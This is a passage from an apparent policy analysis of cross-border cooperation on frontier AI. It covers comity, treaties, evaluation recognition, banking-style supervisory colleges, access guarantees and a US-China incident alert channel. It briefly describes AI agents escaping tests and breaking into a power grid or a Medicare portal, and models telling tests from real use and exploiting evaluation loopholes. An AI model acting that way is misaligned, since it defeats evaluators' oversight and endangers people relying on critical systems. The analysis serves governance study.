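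Until then, the government can get some of what it wants as a customer. The WTO's main rules on opening service markets do not cover what governments buy for their own use, so a ministry may require local inference, logs kept in India and an Indian administrator in its contracts without a law that applies to everyone else. NPCI could ask for the same terms, but because it is a company owned by banks, it would have to bargain for them like any other customer.

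## Cooperation between authorities of different countries

Moving Claude's servers to Mumbai gave India no say over what the US government lets Anthropic offer in India. Indian officials have to deal with American officials to influence that. Governments have several established ways to cooperate, from voluntary restraint to binding treaties, and in 2026 they mostly used the weaker ones.

### What each form can compel

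Comity is voluntary restraint out of respect for another state's interests. A court may decline to hear a case on this ground even when it has authority to do so. American buyers of vitamin C won a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices. The manufacturers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2021 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case on grounds of comity. The dismissal ended the conflict between the manufacturers' duties under Chinese and American law, but it left the buyers without the damages they had won.

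Comity can also mean acting at another state's request. Under a 1991 agreement on competition law, the United States and the European Commission may ask each other to investigate. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the Commission to find out whether European airlines were putting an American reservation system at a disadvantage. The Commission pursued Air France, which accepted a code of conduct in 2000. Australia could have made a similar request about OpenAI after the Medicare break-in. An American authority could have refused, and it could have acted only if OpenAI had broken an American rule.

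| Form | What it can compel | Conflict it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comity | Nothing | A conflict of duties, if one state gives way | The loss to the state that gave way |
| Information-sharing agreement | Usually nothing; at most an answer from the other authority | Duplicate questions to one developer | Any order or ban already in force |
| Joint testing | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives the testers access | Disputes about what a model can do | Disputes about who may use it |
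| Recognition of another state's evaluation | Acceptance of the result, if the recognising state has bound itself | Repeated tests by many states | Threats that the foreign test did not cover |
| Treaty duty | Action by the states that joined; companies only through national law | A conflict of duties, if the states change their rules | Anything done by states outside the treaty |

Treaties can settle conflicts that courts otherwise handle case by case. A 2010 American law told foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority, which privacy law in many countries forbade. The United States then signed agreements with those countries, including India in 2015. Under most of them, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data on. A similar agreement could let an American laboratory run CERT-In's tests and send back the results. But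 the United States had a strong reason to negotiate the tax agreements because it wanted the data, whereas with frontier models other countries are asking it for help. The cybercrime conventions also impose duties, but these concern crimes and evidence, not the release of models.

None of these forms of cooperation settles a dispute between ministries at home. At most, a foreign partner may force a government to choose a single contact point by insisting on one.

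### Central banks and security agencies

In April 2026, Reserve Bank of India officials consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England about Mythos, according to one unnamed source cited by Reuters. Their preliminary view of the risk matched that of other regulators. The Reserve Bank sent its advisory to Indian banks five days after the report. The talks may have influenced the advisory, though no public evidence shows this.

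India gained information from these talks. The Bank of England was probably a better source than the Federal Reserve, which did not have the model, because it could draw on the AI Security Institute, which had tested it. Neither central bank could give India access. The Reserve Bank of India was considering approaching Anthropic directly, which would have made little sense if its counterparts could have arranged access.

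*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a rare joint call to action by security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The article appeared on 23 June, when the American export order was still keeping Anthropic's two newest models from the other four members despite their close intelligence ties.

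A public warning can spread quickly and also helps countries outside the group, because a bank in Nairobi can follow the same advice as one in Toronto. On 22 October security agencies were urging organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline, and central banks were monitoring what *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) called a global threat. Such warnings need no treaty and create no conflict of duties. But neither they nor the Financial Stability Board's August letter give readers access to a model or a legal claim against anyone.

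### Joint work by the AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and the institutes belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU was a founding member, but India was not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the network's joint exercise in testing agents in July 2025 and its statement of agreed practices for automated evaluations in February 2026.

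This work mainly gives the members better methods. Two laboratories can test the same agent and get different results because one allowed it more attempts or better tools. If they agree on such details beforehand, each can make more use of the other's findings. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 went further by giving every government facts about a particular model shortly before anyone could download it.

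Membership in the network does not guarantee access to a closed model, and the June order made no exception for Britain's institute. The network also has no power to make a developer repair a model or compensate a victim.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 20 September in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

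Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House nevertheless announced on 25 September that the two countries had established a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Both accounts can be right, since a government can announce an understanding without signing anything.

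*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both this article and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) report that the U.S.-China dialogue on AI was to meet by November.

The U.S.-China alert channel was still under development in November. Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but his remarks included no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not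 specify who would staff it.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the control system of an American power grid. Officials in Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick, credible message from Beijing could stop them from retaliating, which would also benefit other countries. But a government can only report an incident it knows about. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and a hotline between governments would not have shortened that delay.

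If the same agent entered an Indian hospital's systems, the announcement would not require either government to tell India. Through the channel, the two governments have promised information only to each other, and their countries build nearly all frontier models. The channel gives neither government access to the other's models or any remedy. Their plan to exchange good practice on testing models before release might eventually help other countries if they publish what they agree on.

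### Could India or the EU rely on a foreign evaluation?

Recognition means that one authority accepts another's evaluation in place of its own. Ansari treats it as something no jurisdiction can build alone. Recognition already exists for security products such as firewalls. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty countries, including India, accept each other's certificates, but only up to a fairly basic level of scrutiny. Each certificate covers a particular version of a product.

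For a frontier model, the case for relying on a British or American evaluation needs four premises:

1. The laboratory tested the same version of the model that people can use or attack with here.
2. It tested for the threats that this country faces.
3. It disclosed everything that matters for the decision.
4. It is competent and has no reason to distort the result.
5. Therefore this country can rely on the result.

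Developers change their products often, so the version tested may not be the version in use. Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 before restoring it on 1 July, so a test of the safeguards it had on 9 June would have been out of date by then. Indian officials cannot inspect the weights of a closed model to see whether they have changed, and Ansari warns that a company may lie about which model it is serving. A developer could promise to report every important change, and the laboratory could repeat the affected tests, but India would still depend on the developer's honesty.

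A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, even if it has not been changed. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

The premise that India and Britain face the same threats holds fairly well for common software, since a flaw in a web browser is as dangerous in one country as in the other. It fails for systems that exist only in India, such as the UPI payment network. The British test network also had no active defenders, so its results are weak evidence about well-guarded banks in any country. Safeguards may work less well in Hindi or Tamil than in English, and a laboratory that tests only in English would not detect the difference.

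A laboratory has good reason not to publish working exploits, and the American procedure of June 2026 relies on classified tests. An Indian official may therefore see the conclusions without the evidence behind them.

Relying on a competent foreign authority can fail if that authority lacks the full facts, as happened in aviation with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world relied on its American certification, but Boeing employees had misled the American regulator about one of the aircraft's flight-control systems. Crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European regulators then carried out their own review before they let the aircraft fly again.

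An Indian security official relying on American evaluations of frontier models would have to consider the American government's other interests. The government buys these models and wants American companies to stay ahead, and its intelligence agencies may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw they can use. These interests do not prove that American evaluators would mislead India. Britain's institute is more independent in one respect, because Britain has no frontier developer to protect. However, the institute needs the goodwill of American companies, and sometimes an American licence, to do its work.

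These premises matter much less when a test finds a danger. If British testers watch a model write a working exploit, that ability is established whatever else they failed to test, and India can act on the finding the same day. A finding that the model is safe needs all four premises, because a single missed threat or later change can make it wrong. An affected state can therefore sensibly accept foreign warnings long before foreign approvals.

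India does not require anyone to evaluate a frontier model, so CERT-In may use the results of a foreign evaluation however it likes. The EU's AI Act does require an evaluation. It allows agreements with other countries on testing bodies for high-risk systems but has no comparable procedure for general-purpose models. A developer could include British results in its own evaluation, but the AI Office could still find them insufficient.

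Recognition of other countries' test results would be most useful for avoiding repeated testing by dozens of states. It could also resolve a conflict between an Indian testing order and an American ban on foreign access, as could a test that an American laboratory runs for CERT-In. But recognition would give India only a test result, not access to the model. Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with common methods and joint evaluations and only "gradually" exploring recognition, which seems right because many of the premises are still doubtful.

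### What banking supervisors do

An international bank also answers to many governments. Supervisors deal with this through colleges, standing groups in which the bank's home supervisor meets supervisors from the other countries where it operates. They compare findings, coordinate inspections and prepare for a crisis. The Reserve Bank has set up colleges for Indian banks with large foreign operations, including the State Bank of India.

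Most supervisory colleges cannot give a bank orders. The EU is a partial exception, because supervisors there must try to reach joint decisions on how much capital a banking group needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle some disputes. Elsewhere each supervisor decides for itself, and its influence comes from its power to restrict the bank's business in its own country.

Colleges of supervisors can fail badly, as one did with BCCI, an international bank that hid a huge fraud by spreading its business across countries. Supervisors from several countries formed the college in the late 1980s but did not uncover the fraud in time, and authorities closed the bank in 1991. The central bankers of the Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. These require a capable home authority to supervise the whole banking group and allow a host country to restrict a bank that has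 no such supervisor.

A college for Anthropic or OpenAI would not currently meet that standard, because no American agency supervises either company as the Federal Reserve supervises a bank, and the American testing procedure is formally voluntary. A banking college includes countries where the bank does business, but a model can endanger a country where its developer has no customers. A college for an AI developer would therefore have to admit some countries because they are exposed to the risk.

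Swift, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, may be a better precedent because it is a technology supplier. Belgium's central bank leads its oversight, working with the other G10 central banks, and a wider forum includes the Reserve Bank of India. The overseers rely largely on persuasion, and Swift has a strong reason to cooperate because its customers are mostly banks that the same authorities supervise. A frontier AI developer sells to customers in many industries, so central banks would have less influence over it.

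Either arrangement could spare a developer dozens of similar questionnaires and give India a regular forum to ask its own questions, but it would not have stopped the June export order.

### Negotiated guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states without a frontier developer negotiate, alone or in groups, guarantees of continued access to frontier AI, similar to the assurances governments give each other on energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation before any restriction, remedies, and exemptions for allies.

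The United States would give up little by publishing its criteria for restrictions. The June letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction, so a foreign bank could not judge whether it would happen again. Promising to consult foreign authorities first is harder, because a government that believes it has found a dangerous flaw will want to act within hours and tell few people.

Exemptions from access restrictions would help most. Woodward and Rogoyski want allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders to keep access to AI models even when the public loses it. The Commerce Department can exempt named organisations, as its list of 26 June did for American ones. It could guarantee India's CERT-In a place on such a list in advance, but India would first have to persuade Washington to treat it like an ally, which the Biden administration's export rule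 did not do.

Cooperation is weakest on remedies. The United States is unlikely to let a foreign tribunal decide whether its national security required a ban. In August 2024, India and the United States signed a non-binding security-of-supply arrangement for defence goods, in which each promises to help the other obtain priority deliveries. A similar arrangement for AI models would be useful, but a hospital could not sue to enforce it.

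A guarantee also requires concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in return for American AI infrastructure. They expect foreign revenue to make American companies oppose new cutoffs, but concede that the June order overrode commercial interests.

Countries could depend less on promises by preparing for AI supply failures as they already do for oil. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so they can manage for a while if a supplier fails. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries store an open-weight AI model at home, keep enough computers to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. They also advise using two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice, that means one American and one Chinese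 supplier. India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020 and would find it hard to accept a Chinese supplier for a payment system.

The proposal is therefore most convincing as a way to protect a short list of defenders from suddenly losing access. It would not help the victim of a break-in by a foreign agent, who needs evidence and compensation rather than access.

### How many countries can enforce anything across borders

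Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries, including Australia, Canada, India, China and the United States, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows the share of these countries with what they call relatively stable arrangements.

| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Taking part in international bodies, standards and shared evaluation methods | More than half |
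| Reporting AI incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |

Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries, or seven at most, qualified on enforcement, and that probably overstates how many can make a foreign developer obey. To qualify, a country needed a record of cooperating with another country on an AI-related investigation or enforcement, a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider, and either a channel for cross-border disputes or a review of foreign services. A ruling counts whether or not the company obeys it, so Italy's order against DeepSeek would count.

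However, Qiao and colleagues may have missed arrangements that governments keep secret, and intelligence agencies share much that they never publish. The comparison also ended before the United States and China announced their channel. Its sample leans towards rich countries, which make up 13 of the 24 and scored higher overall, so the share among all countries is probably lower.
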